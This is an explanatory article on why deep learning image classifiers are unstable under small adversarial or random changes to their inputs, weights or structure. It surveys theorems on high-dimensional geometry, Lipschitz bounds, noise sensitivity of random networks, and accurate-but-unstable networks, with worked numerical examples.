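# Instability of deep learning classifiers to changes in the network and to random noise

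## What it means for a classifier to be unstable

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In deep learning, that function is a neural network, a chain of simple numerical steps whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. The input is often an image, given as a list of pixel values. A classifier is unstable when a small change to the input or to the network alters the class it returns. An accurate classifier can still be unstable. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, show a photograph that an 18-layer network correctly labels as a peacock. After a change too faint to see, the network labels it as a scorpion.

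Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported inputs of this kind and named them adversarial examples. They used optimisation to adjust an image to maximise the network's error, and the same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different images. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, put changes to the input and small changes to the system itself into one mathematical framework. Part of their mathematics came from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018), which looked for ways to correct a system's mistakes with little computation and without retraining it. Such a correction is a small addition to the system, and a similar addition can insert an error.

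### A small network, worked through

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. Every neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is often the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the largest score.

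Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and two classes, A and B. All biases are zero. The middle neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the scores are h₁ for A and 2h₂ for B. For the input (2, 1) the middle values are 3 and 1, so A scores 3, B scores 2 and the network returns A. The score gap, the winner's score minus the runner-up's, is 1.

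The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two scores are equal. Around (2, 1) it is the straight line x₁ = 3x₂. The nearest point on that line is (2.1, 0.7), so the input's distance to the boundary is about 0.32. Moving the input slightly past the line, to (2.11, 0.67), gives scores of 2.78 and 2.88 and changes the answer to B.

Changing the network can also change this answer, even when the input stays at (2, 1). Raising the weight of 2 in B's score to 3.1 changes the answer because B then scores 3.1 against A's 3. Deleting the first middle neuron also changes it, by reducing A's score to zero.

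### What changes, and how the change comes about

A perturbation is a change of a stated size to a classifier's input, weights or structure (its neurons and connections). Someone may choose the perturbation to change the classifier's answer, or it may come from a probability distribution independent of the classifier. Most confusion in this subject comes from applying a result about one combination of what is perturbed and how the perturbation is chosen to a different combination.

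| | Adversarial | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Someone adjusts the peacock photograph until the network returns "scorpion" | Sensor noise in the camera disturbs the pixel values |
| Weights | A programmer edits a few stored numbers so that one particular image gets the wrong class | A memory fault flips one binary digit of a stored weight |
| Structure | A programmer adds a neuron that responds to one image and stays at zero on others | A fault silences a neuron, whatever its role |

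The two lower rows overlap, since deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. But adding a neuron may have an effect that no edit to the existing weights can reproduce. Tyukin and colleagues call such a change a stealth attack when it alters the output on a chosen input but leaves the outputs on the owner's validation set (the held-out examples used for checking) almost unchanged.

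The size of a perturbation also needs a definition. It can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel value or as the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 gives a size of 0.01 by the first measure and 0.55 by the second. When every pixel value changes equally, the ratio between the two measures grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Specifying a random perturbation requires stating its distribution as well as its size.

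### Two definitions of stability

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions, both for a classifier f at a single input x.

A classifier f is ε-stable at an input x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every change s of length at most ε. It is ε-unstable at x if at least one such change alters its output.

The other definition uses a probability distribution μ over the changes of length at most ε. The classifier is ε-stable at x with confidence υ if a change drawn from μ has probability at least υ of not changing the answer.

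Stability at an input implies stability with confidence 1, whatever the distribution, but the converse is false. In the small network, the boundary is 0.32 away from the input (2, 1), so the network is not 0.4-stable there. But the boundary cuts off only about 5.6% of the area of the disc of radius 0.4 around the input, so the network is 0.4-stable with confidence 0.94 when changes are drawn uniformly from that disc. Ten random changes would more likely than not reveal no failure. Even confidence 1 does not guarantee stability, because random draws almost surely miss a set of zero volume, and such a set can still contain a change that alters the answer. Sutton and colleagues call this combination deterministic instability with probabilistic stability.

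Neither definition depends on whether the classifier is correct, so a classifier that returns A for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Sutton and colleagues write the definitions for inputs, but the definitions also apply to weights if s stands for a change to the list of weights instead of the list of pixels. For changes to the network's structure, the number of neurons altered is a more natural measure of size than a length.

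### Geometry in high dimension

In two dimensions, the sliver was 5.6% of the disc. Images have far more dimensions, and volume in high dimensions behaves in ways that drawings on paper do not suggest. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions.

Shrinking the radius of an n-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99ⁿ. This leaves 97% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of the 3,072-dimensional ball's volume therefore lies in the outermost 1% of its radius.

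The volume also crowds towards the equator, meaning any flat cut through the centre. In three dimensions, 15% of a ball of radius 1 lies within 0.1 of such a cut. In n = 3,072 dimensions, all but about two parts in ten million does. Both facts can hold because the squared coordinates of a point on the surface sum to 1, and with 3,072 of them sharing that total, the typical coordinate is only about 1/√n, or 0.018 in size. Bastounis and colleagues use this in a short proof. The average of x₁² for a random point on the surface is 1/n, so by Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a with probability at most its average divided by a), at least 98% of points on the surface lie within 0.134 of the equator. The two-in-ten-million figure comes from a sharper estimate, in which the share of the ball farther than t from the cut is at most (1 − t²) to the power n/2.

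Two random directions are therefore nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is the coordinate of one along the other, which is typically around 0.018, so the angle is typically about one degree from a right angle. The probability that it differs from a right angle by more than six degrees is below one in a million.

A deliberately chosen perturbation can change a classifier's score far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, every weight is +1 or −1, and each pixel value may move by 0.01. Someone who knows the weights can raise the score by 30.7 by moving every pixel in the direction that increases it. If coin flips decide the directions, most contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.55. The random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the direction that raises the score fastest, which is why random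 noise is rarely harmful.

### From volume to data

These statements are about volume, but photographs are not evenly distributed in a ball. To relate volume to probability, the theorems use an assumption called smeared absolute continuity, which Gorban and colleagues introduced. Ordinary absolute continuity requires sets of zero volume to have zero probability, while the smeared version requires sets of very small volume to have very small probability. In its original form, for constants α > 0, γ > 0 and 0 < β < 1, any convex set that occupies at most a fraction αⁿ of the n-dimensional unit ball contains a given data point with probability at most γβⁿ, wherever the other data points lie.

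Sutton and colleagues use a simpler condition on a single data point. The data lie in some ball of radius r, with a probability density p that satisfies

p(x) ≤ A / (volume of the ball)

everywhere in it, for some constant A. Since 1 / (volume of the ball) is the density of evenly spread data, A is a cap on how many times denser than even the data may become at any point, and A = 1 means perfectly even. It follows that a region with a share q of the volume holds at most a share Aq of the data. If A is 1,000, the inner ball of radius 0.99r still holds no more than about 4 parts in 10¹¹ of the data, so the geometry survives a good deal of clumping. Tyukin and colleagues ask for less, a bounded density only inside some ball that holds a fixed share of one class.

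It is much less clear how well real images meet the condition. Gorban and colleagues themselves point out that data can have far fewer dimensions than the space they sit in. If photographs varied in only 50 independent directions, they would have no density in pixel space, and no finite A would satisfy the condition. The analysis would have to be done within those 50 directions, where the outermost hundredth of the ball holds about 39% of the volume, a much weaker effect. Tyukin and colleagues let their input be the list of values inside the network, so n may be the dimension of a latent space, the space of values that an intermediate layer produces, instead of the number of pixels.

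### The Lipschitz bound

A more direct way to limit instability is to limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d.

For a single layer this is easy to bound. The weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, the largest ratio of output length to input length. The bias shifts every output equally and drops out of any difference, and the ReLU never stretches anything. When one layer feeds the next, their constants multiply, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out, so

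L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖

for a network with k layers of weights.

In the small network the norms are √2 and 2, and their product is about 2.83. The score gap is a difference of two scores, so it can shrink at most √2 times as fast as the pair of scores moves, or at most 4 per unit of input distance. The gap at (2, 1) is 1, so no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can change the answer there. A proof of this kind is called a certificate, and this one required no search through perturbations. The shortest perturbation that does change the answer has length 0.32, so the bound is about a fifth too low.

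The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a much looser bound for deep networks. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it "very pessimistic" and meaningless for networks with many layers. It assumes that each layer receives its signal in exactly the direction it stretches most, and that the ReLUs block none of it. They also give a sharper bound, which takes the worst case over every pattern of active and inactive neurons, but the number of patterns doubles with each neuron, so the bound is infeasible to compute for many networks.

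A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee stability either, because stability depends on the size of the constant relative to the gap. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that large Lipschitz constants cause adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues show that a classifier with a flat boundary and no steep slopes can be just as vulnerable if typical data lie close to the boundary, as they may well do in high dimensions.

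The product of norms is also of little use when the network itself changes. It compares two inputs on a fixed network, but measuring the effect of a changed weight requires comparing two networks on the same input. If A's score in the small network is given a bias of −1.1, then at (2, 1) A scores 1.9 and B scores 2, so the answer changes to B. The product stays at 2.83 because it does not include biases. Raising the weight 2 to 3.1 does change the product, but the new value bounds the new network's sensitivity to its inputs, not its difference from the old network. That difference depends on the signal passing through the altered weight, here h₂ = 1. Bastounis and colleagues also call the bound uninformative for stealth attacks.

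### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on instability comes from proofs, which cover every case that meets their conditions, including networks nobody has built yet. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), for example, proves that for networks of certain shapes there are data distributions on which a network can fit its training and validation data without error and still be unstable. The theorem does not establish whether photographs follow such a distribution.

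A result computed for a given network, like the figure of 0.25 above, needs no assumption about where the data come from and holds for that network at that input. If the computation doesn't give a guarantee, the network may still be stable and the bound may be loose. Controlled experiments measure how often answers change for particular networks, data and perturbations. They can prove an instability by finding one, but after a run without failures, untried perturbations could still change the answer, as in the example of the sliver in the disc.

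Of these methods, only observing hardware in actual use shows how often memory corrupts stored numbers and in what patterns. It doesn't show whether a corrupted weight changes any answer, which requires testing a network on some inputs.

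## Theorems on why random noise rarely reveals a nearby error

In the small two-dimensional network, the boundary lay at about four-fifths of the noise radius, and about one random change in eighteen crossed it. If the boundary lay at the same fraction of the noise radius in 3,072 dimensions, the chance of crossing it would be below 1 in 10⁶⁵⁴. Sutton and colleagues prove a bound that gives such figures for any dimension, as long as the boundary is flat within the noise radius.

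### A flat boundary near one input

Suppose an input x lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is larger than ε. The answer changes only if the noisy input lands in the cap of the ball beyond the boundary, so the chance of a change is the cap's share of the ball's volume.

That cap fits inside half of a smaller ball. Let c be the point of the boundary nearest to x. Any point in the cap has some height h above x, measured towards c, and some sideways distance w. The height is at least ε, and h² + w² is at most δ² because the point lies in the noise ball. Its squared distance from c is then

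(h − ε)² + w² = (h² + w²) − 2εh + ε² ≤ δ² − 2ε² + ε² = δ² − ε².

So the whole cap lies within √(δ² − ε²) of c, on the far side of a plane through c. Volume in n dimensions scales with the n-th power of the radius, which gives

chance of crossing ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 images, where n = 3,072, noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary (δ = 5ε) has at most a 3 in 10²⁸ chance of crossing it. At δ = 10ε, the bound is about 1 in 10⁷, and the exact probability is about 1.4 in 10⁸, roughly a seventh of the bound. A tester drawing noise of this length would need tens of millions of draws on average to see one failure, although a change a tenth as long in the right direction is enough to cause one.

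The argument holds for any data distribution because x is fixed, but it requires the boundary to be flat throughout the noise ball. At δ = 10ε, the ball's radius is ten times the distance from x to the boundary. Trained networks fail under noise of this relative size more often than the bound allows, so either their boundaries curve within the ball or the search for the nearest error missed a closer one.

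### Two balls of data

A single input near a boundary could be a rare case, so Sutton and colleagues construct an example in which an accurate classifier has a boundary near almost all of its data. They place two classes in two overlapping balls of radius 1, whose centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance ε from it. The density in each ball is at most A times the uniform density. The classifier labels each input by which side of the boundary it lies on.

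The classifier misclassifies a point only if the point lies more than ε beyond the equator of its own ball. A high-dimensional ball has almost no volume there, so the classifier is accurate. Its error rate is at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2). With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and A = 1, this bound is 1 in 10⁷.

Almost every point is vulnerable for the same reason: most points lie near the equator of their ball, which is only ε from the boundary. The share of points that no change of length δ can push across the boundary is at most ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2), for δ between ε and 1 + ε. At δ = 0.2, a small change compared with the balls' radius of 1, this bound is again 1 in 10⁷.

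Random noise rarely finds these errors. If someone draws both a data point and a change from a ball of radius δ, the classifier gets the result wrong with probability at most

A (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

For δ = 0.2 this is about 2 in 100,000. The bound weakens for longer noise or a smaller gap. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 2.5, the noise is fifty times as long as ε, and the bound in 3,072 dimensions is 73%, which is useless. For the same ε and δ, the bound is about 2 in a billion for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels (n = 196,608).

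An attacker can find the harmful direction with one gradient computation. The classifier's score depends only on the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, so the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) points straight at the boundary from every input. The attacker then searches along that direction for the right perturbation length.

The same change can also alter the classifier's answer for many inputs. Suppose a change pushes one data point past the boundary by more than γ. Sutton and colleagues prove that, with probability at least (1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))², every such change also alters the answer for another random point of the same class. Two points that both lie within γ/2 of their ball's equator differ by at most γ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so a change that pushes one across by more than γ also pushes the other across. For γ = 0.1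 and A = 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the probability is at least about 96%.

All five results follow from the choice of a small ε. The model shows that high accuracy, widespread vulnerability and rare failures under random noise can occur together, but it doesn't explain why training would leave the boundary so close to the data.

### Curved boundaries

Sutton and colleagues extend every part of the model except the gradient result to curved boundaries. They describe the boundary by its height above or below each point of a plane. For the result on random noise, this height must have a finite Lipschitz constant L. The data may follow any distribution, but the bounds then include the probability that data lie close to the plane and the probability that the boundary is far from it. Calculating a number from the theorem requires values for both.

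The slope L limits how much noise the theorem can cover. A random change is nearly all sideways, and over a sideways distance δ the boundary can rise or fall by as much as Lδ, which may bring it to the input's height. The factor that shrinks exponentially with n therefore helps only when the input's height above or below the sheet exceeds roughly Lδ. With L = 0.1, noise can be up to about ten times as long as that height. Once L exceeds 1 (a slope of 45 degrees), high dimension no longer helps, because the theorem covers only inputs too far from the boundary for the noise to reach.

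The argument still works with more than two classes, as long as few of them meet near the input. The probability that random noise causes an error is then at most the sum of the bounds for the separate boundaries, which is still tiny because there are only a few of them and each is tiny.

### Random noise can be √n times longer

The same geometry determines how large random noise must be to cause an error. A random unit vector in n dimensions has a component of only about 1/√n along the line from the input to the boundary, so noise needs a length of about ε√n to cover a distance ε along that line.

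Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this for linear classifiers with two classes. They fix a tolerated failure rate q below 1/12 and take the largest radius at which at most a share q of random changes alter the answer. On average over the data, that radius is at least

√n / √(2 ln(2/q))

times the distance to the boundary, and at most 1/√(1 − (12q)^(1/n)) times that distance. Both factors grow like √n when q stays fixed. At q = 0 the ratio is exactly 1, because noise that may never change the answer has to stop short of the boundary.

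Their running example uses images that contain one vertical or horizontal line. In a 50-by-50-pixel version, every pixel is also made 0.002 brighter if the line is vertical and 0.002 darker if it is horizontal. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, although it ignores the line. An attacker can defeat it by shifting all 2,500 pixels by 0.002, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.1. Random noise must be 15 to 34 times as long to change 1% of the answers, or typically 0.03 to 0.07 per pixel.

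In a test on handwritten digits, Fawzi and colleagues found a ratio of about 12 for a linear classifier that separates fours from fives. The images have 784 pixels, so the predicted ratio for a flat boundary with q = 1% is √784/2.33, also about 12. Polynomial classifiers of degree two and three, whose boundaries are curved, had only slightly lower ratios of 11 and 10.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied noise between the random and worst cases. Their attacker may search for the most harmful change to an n-dimensional input, but only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The best available change follows the projection of the shortest path to the boundary onto those directions. If the shortest path has length ε, its projection has length about ε√(m/n), so the attacker needs a change of length about ε√(n/m). Setting m = 1 gives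 the random case, and m = n gives the worst case.

Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a randomly chosen 1% of the directions can change the answer with noise only ten times longer than the shortest harmful change, whatever the dimension. For linear classifiers with any number of classes, the theorem holds with high probability, and its constants are close to 1 when m is at least 250. They are much further from 1 when m = 1, because a single random direction may point towards the boundary or run almost parallel to it.

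For nonlinear classifiers, the 2016 theorem requires a boundary that bends very little. It measures curvature by R, the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at every point, from either side, without crossing it. If the attacker controls 307 of 3,072 directions, R must be at least about 62 times the distance to the boundary for the theorem to hold with 80% probability. For a single random direction and the same probability, R must be more than ten million times that distance. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues found ratios close to the predicted ones in experiments on trained deep networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise describes how the boundary of a trained network usually looks far away in slices of the input space along random directions.

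### The result depends on how noise is scaled

The component of random noise along the path to the boundary is close to Gaussian, with standard deviation δ/√n. For a flat boundary the chance of crossing is therefore about

Φ(−ε√n / δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. The chance vanishes as n grows if ε and δ stay fixed. But a camera sensor doesn't produce noise of fixed total length. It disturbs each pixel by a similar amount however many pixels there are, and the total length grows with their number.

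Suppose each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The component of the noise towards the boundary is a weighted sum of these n values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is also s. The chance of crossing the boundary is therefore Φ(−ε/s), whatever the value of n.

| Input dimension n | Noise uniform in a ball of radius 10ε | Noise with standard deviation ε/2 per pixel | Typical total length of the per-pixel noise |
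|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 2.3% | 5ε |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 2.3% | 16ε |
| 3,072 | 1.4 in 10⁸ | 2.3% | 28ε |
| 196,608 | below 1 in 10⁴²⁹ | 2.3% | 222ε |

Sutton and colleagues argue that their finding does not depend on drawing noise from a ball, because Gaussian noise in high dimension behaves like noise from a ball whose radius grows with √n. But with a radius that grows this way, the bound does not shrink to zero. If δ = s√n with s fixed, ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) tends to ½ exp(−ε²/(2s²)). Sutton and colleagues give a similar warning about noise with a fixed maximum change per pixel.

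Both scalings are correct, and at a given n both imply that random noise has to be about √n times longer than the shortest harmful change before it often causes errors. Predicting what happens as images get larger also requires knowing how ε changes. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that in untrained networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers, the shortest harmful change is proportional to the input's length divided by √n. For an image, this ratio is the typical size of one pixel value, which doesn't depend on the resolution. In these networks ε therefore stays about the same as n grows. If the boundary is close to flat, so does the chance that a given amount of noise per pixel changes the answer.

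### When no gap separates the classes

In the two-ball model, typical data points lie about ε from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also study a model in which this gap can close. They cut a ball in half, assign one half to each class, and separate the flat faces by 2ε. The boundary runs midway between the faces, and the classifier makes no errors.

If ε is positive, every data point is at least ε from the boundary, and the flat-boundary bound applies to each of them. The chance that random noise changes an answer is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), which vanishes as n grows. (Sutton and colleagues print ¼ in place of ½. That constant is too small for long noise, because noise much longer than the data's spread sends about half of all points to the wrong side.)

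If ε is zero, the effect disappears. The data still concentrate near the flat faces, so a typical point lies within about 1/√n of the boundary. The noise's component towards the boundary is about δ/√n. Both shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the chance of crossing approaches a constant. Sutton and colleagues prove that this chance stays above zero. A direct calculation with the Gaussian approximation gives arctan(δ)/π, which is 25% for noise as long as the ball's radius and 6% for noise a fifth as long. A tester would find failures within a few dozen draws.

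Random testing therefore works well on the classifier with the smaller margin. For data lying exactly on a flat boundary, half of all random changes would cross it. If the data is a modest, fixed distance away, random noise rarely crosses the boundary, but a change in a computed direction still can.

### Counting the flat pieces of a deep network

The curved-boundary theorems describe the boundary by its slope or curvature, which are hard to determine for a trained network. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) uses the number of neurons instead.

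Her starting point is one neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its boundary is flat. If an input lies at distance a from it, and the noise is uniform on a sphere of radius r, where r is at least a, the output changes with probability below exp(−a²n/(2r²)). This is almost the bound of Sutton and colleagues, and slightly weaker. With N such neurons in a single layer, the network's output can change only if the noise crosses at least one of N flat boundaries, so the chance is at most

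N exp(−a²n/(2r²)),

where a is now the distance to the nearest of them.

Deep ReLU networks have a similar structure. At a given input, every ReLU either passes its total on or outputs zero. While that pattern of active and inactive neurons stays the same, the whole network is one linear function of the input, and each neuron would switch state at one flat face. Kůrková proves that the input space therefore splits into convex pieces with flat faces, that the class is constant on each piece, and that no piece has more than N faces, where N is the number of neurons in the network. Noise that changes the answer has to cross one of these faces, so the same sum of probabilities applies. The guarantee improves quickly with the dimension and worsens only in proportion to N, however the neurons are arranged in layers. It holds for any weights, trained or random, and for every input that doesn't lie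 exactly on a face.

For 3,072 dimensions, 10,000 neurons and noise five times as long as a, the chance that the noise changes the classifier's answer is at most 2 in 10²³. For noise ten times as long as a, the chance is at most 0.2%. With noise of that length and five million neurons, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

The result's weakness is its dependence on a, the distance from the input to the nearest face of the piece. At most faces, one neuron switches on or off without changing the answer, so the decision boundary may be much farther away. The claim that robustness falls only mildly with the number of neurons N holds for a fixed a, but adding neurons adds faces, so a tends to shrink as N grows. If the faces lay at random distances from the input, the nearest of 10,000 would be about 10,000 times closer than a typical one.

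Kůrková relates her result to a conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. Her bounds support the claim that they are improbable, at least for inputs well inside their piece. But adversarial inputs cannot be dense in the strict sense, because every input in the interior of a piece has a region around it, which may be very small, where the answer cannot change.

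### Very deep random networks

For some networks, tiny random changes to typical inputs alter the answer. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) studies networks whose inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1. Every layer has n neurons, each neuron outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights are untrained, independent Gaussian numbers. The noise flips each input value with a small probability.

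The theorems use two definitions from the theory of functions on binary strings. A sequence of classifiers is noise sensitive if, for any fixed flip probability, the answers before and after the noise become uncorrelated as the input length n grows. It is noise stable if the chance of a changed answer goes to zero with the flip probability, uniformly in n. A weighted majority vote is noise stable. The parity function, which multiplies all the input values together, is noise sensitive because flipping any single value changes the answer.

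Jonasson and colleagues prove that these random networks are noise sensitive if their depth grows without limit as n grows, however slowly, and noise stable if their depth stays bounded. A short calculation shows why depth matters. Take two inputs that differ in a share x of their values. A neuron's total on one input is P + Q and on the other P − Q, where P comes from the values they share and Q from the values that differ. The two signs disagree when Q is larger in size than P. With Gaussian weights the variances of P and Q are in the ratio 1 − x to x, and the probability of disagreement is

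g(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

For small x this is about 0.64√x, which is much larger than x. If 0.1% of the input values differ, about 2% of the first layer's outputs differ, 9% of the second layer's, 19% of the third's and 36% of the fifth's. By the eighth layer 46% differ, close to the 50% expected for two unrelated inputs.

By the same calculation, a network with three layers and an output neuron changes fewer than 5% of its answers only if the noise flips fewer than about one input value in 10¹⁵. The network is noise stable by the definition, as the result for bounded depth states, but no real input is long enough for that to be useful.

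A network's architecture can determine whether it is noise stable or noise sensitive. If the neurons in each layer have strongly correlated weights, they are nearly identical, and the network is noise stable when the correlation approaches 1 fast enough as n grows. Jonasson and colleagues also examine convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small window of the layer below. When every neuron outputs the majority value in its window, the network is noise stable if neighbouring windows are shifted by one position and noise sensitive if the shift is two or more.

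The 2023 networks have no biases. *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (Jonasson, 2026) adds random Gaussian biases whose variance is at most a constant multiple of n. For a typical network, the answers before and after the noise still become uncorrelated if the depth grows faster than log log n and is at most exponential in √n. The lower limit arises because the square root in g spreads a single changed value through the network in only about log log n layers. Beyond the upper limit, the proof no longer rules out that the two signals coincide by chance in some layer, after which they stay identical. The noise can be almost anything that changes at least one input value, subject to a technical condition on how the original and changed inputs are correlated.

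If the networks have biases with variance cn, the share of changed answers, averaged over networks, tends to the solution v of v = (2/π) arcsin √(v/(1 + c)) rather than to one half. For c = 1 this is about 21%. The answers before and after noise can be uncorrelated even though most stay the same, because biases make each network return one class more often. For example, if a network returns one class for 88% of inputs and its answer after noise is in effect an independent draw from the same distribution, its answer changes 21% of the time.

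None of this contradicts Kůrková's bound. A network of sign neurons depends on its input only through the n signs in its first layer, so its answer too can change only at one of n flat boundaries. But for a typical input the nearest boundary is about 1/n away, and flipping one input value is a step of length 2. For a step of that length, n exp(−a²n/(2r²)) is far above 1, so the bound allows any failure rate.

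The activation function makes the largest difference. When a sign neuron's total is near its threshold, an arbitrarily small change in that total can flip its output, whereas a ReLU never enlarges a change. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers are close to linear in a fairly large ball around a typical input. The boundary is nearly flat within such a ball, so adversarial changes exist, but random noise of the same length rarely changes the classification. Jonasson and colleagues describe their setting as fairly far from practice because it uses evenly distributed binary inputs and untrained networks of sign neurons without biases.

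## Theorems on accurate networks that are unstable beside stable ones

Random noise can do as much harm as an attack if the data lie on the decision boundary. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* proves that, for certain data distributions, a network can make no errors on its training or test data, yet on nearly half of those data almost every small random change alters its answer. A second network with the same architecture (the same number of layers and of neurons in each) also makes no errors, and none of those changes alters its answers.

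### Data at the corners of a cube

The construction is easiest to see in two dimensions, using a square around the origin with its corners on the unit circle. The classifier returns 1 inside the square and on its edges, and 0 outside. An input lies at a corner, where the correct answer is 1. A small random step from there stays in the square only if both coordinates move inward, which happens for a quarter of all steps.

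In n dimensions the square becomes a cube with faces at xᵢ = ±1/√n, and its 2ⁿ corners all lie at distance 1 from the origin. A random step from a corner stays inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inward. Each does so with probability one half, so the chance of staying inside is 2⁻ⁿ.

Half of the data's probability is spread equally over these corners, which have label 1. The other half lies on points of the unit sphere outside a larger cube with faces at ±(1 + ε)/√n, for a constant ε, and these points have label 0. Points with different labels are therefore more than ε/√n apart. The label-0 half can lie anywhere on its part of the sphere, so there are infinitely many such distributions.

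The network needs 2n neurons in its first layer, one for each face of the cube. With ReLU neurons it computes

S(x) = −β · Σᵢ [ max(0, xᵢ − 1/√n) + max(0, −xᵢ − 1/√n) ],

where β is any positive number, and it returns 1 if S(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Every term measures how far the input has passed one face, so S is zero throughout the cube and negative outside it. A larger network can pass the same sum through its extra layers unchanged. The network is right on every point that the distribution can produce, including all future ones.

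For n = 10, the cube's faces lie at ±0.316 and it has 1,024 corners, each with probability 1 in 2,048. With ε = 0.5, the larger cube's faces lie at ±0.474. The theorem covers random steps drawn uniformly from a ball of any radius below ε/(2√n), which is 0.079 here. A step from a corner changes the answer with probability 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%, however small the radius.

The number of unstable points in a sample is the number of corners drawn. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that for any q between 0 and ½, a sample of M points contains at least (½ − q)M unstable points with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). With M = 10,000 and q = 0.05, at least 4,500 points are unstable, and the chance of fewer is below exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²². The expected number is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The label-0 points are all stable,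 since they lie more than ε/√n from the cube.

A single random step can also change the answers at nearly the whole sample. The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − m/2ⁿ that one step changes the answers at m unstable points, but this bound is uninformative for 4,500 points in ten dimensions. A direct count is more informative. Any given step moves inward in every coordinate at exactly one of the 1,024 corners, the one opposite to its direction, so it changes the answer at the other 1,023. About five of the 10,000 data points are at the corner where the answer stays the same.

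### A stable network with almost the same weights

Moving the network's faces outward to ±(1 + ε/2)/√n, halfway across the gap, makes it stable without introducing errors. In the ten-dimensional example, the faces move from 0.316 to 0.395. Every corner then lies 0.079 inside the nearest faces and the label-0 points are at least as far outside, so no step shorter than 0.079 from any of these points changes the network's answer.

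Both networks have first-layer weights of β and −β and differ only in their biases, by βε/(2√n), which is 0.079β in the example. With β = 10⁻⁶, the largest difference between their parameters is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* uses a small enough β to prove that the parameters of a stable and an unstable network can be arbitrarily close. A large enough β makes them arbitrarily far apart.

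The two networks are close only because of their scale. For any β, the stable network's biases are 25% larger than the unstable network's. Computers usually store weights with a fixed relative precision, so rounding errors would not turn one network into the other, even at β = 10⁻⁶.

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case, a classifier with a single weight w that returns the sign of w·tanh(x). Setting w to 0.0005 or to −0.0005 gives two classifiers whose weights differ by 0.001 and whose answers differ at every input except zero. Both have their only boundary at x = 0, so they are equally stable to changes in the input. Stability to input changes therefore does not imply stability to weight changes.

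The cube networks, even the stable one, have the same weakness. The stable network's sum S is exactly zero inside its cube, which is the threshold for returning 1. Adding any negative bias to the output makes the network return 0 at every corner and get half of the data wrong.

### Why small weights and small slopes do not help

Training often penalizes large weights or limits the Lipschitz constant to try to make the classifier more stable. In the cube example, neither affects stability. The Lipschitz constant of S is at most β√n, so it can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking β, but this doesn't change the sign of S at any point, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Von Berg and colleagues note that, for classifiers in general, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any answer.

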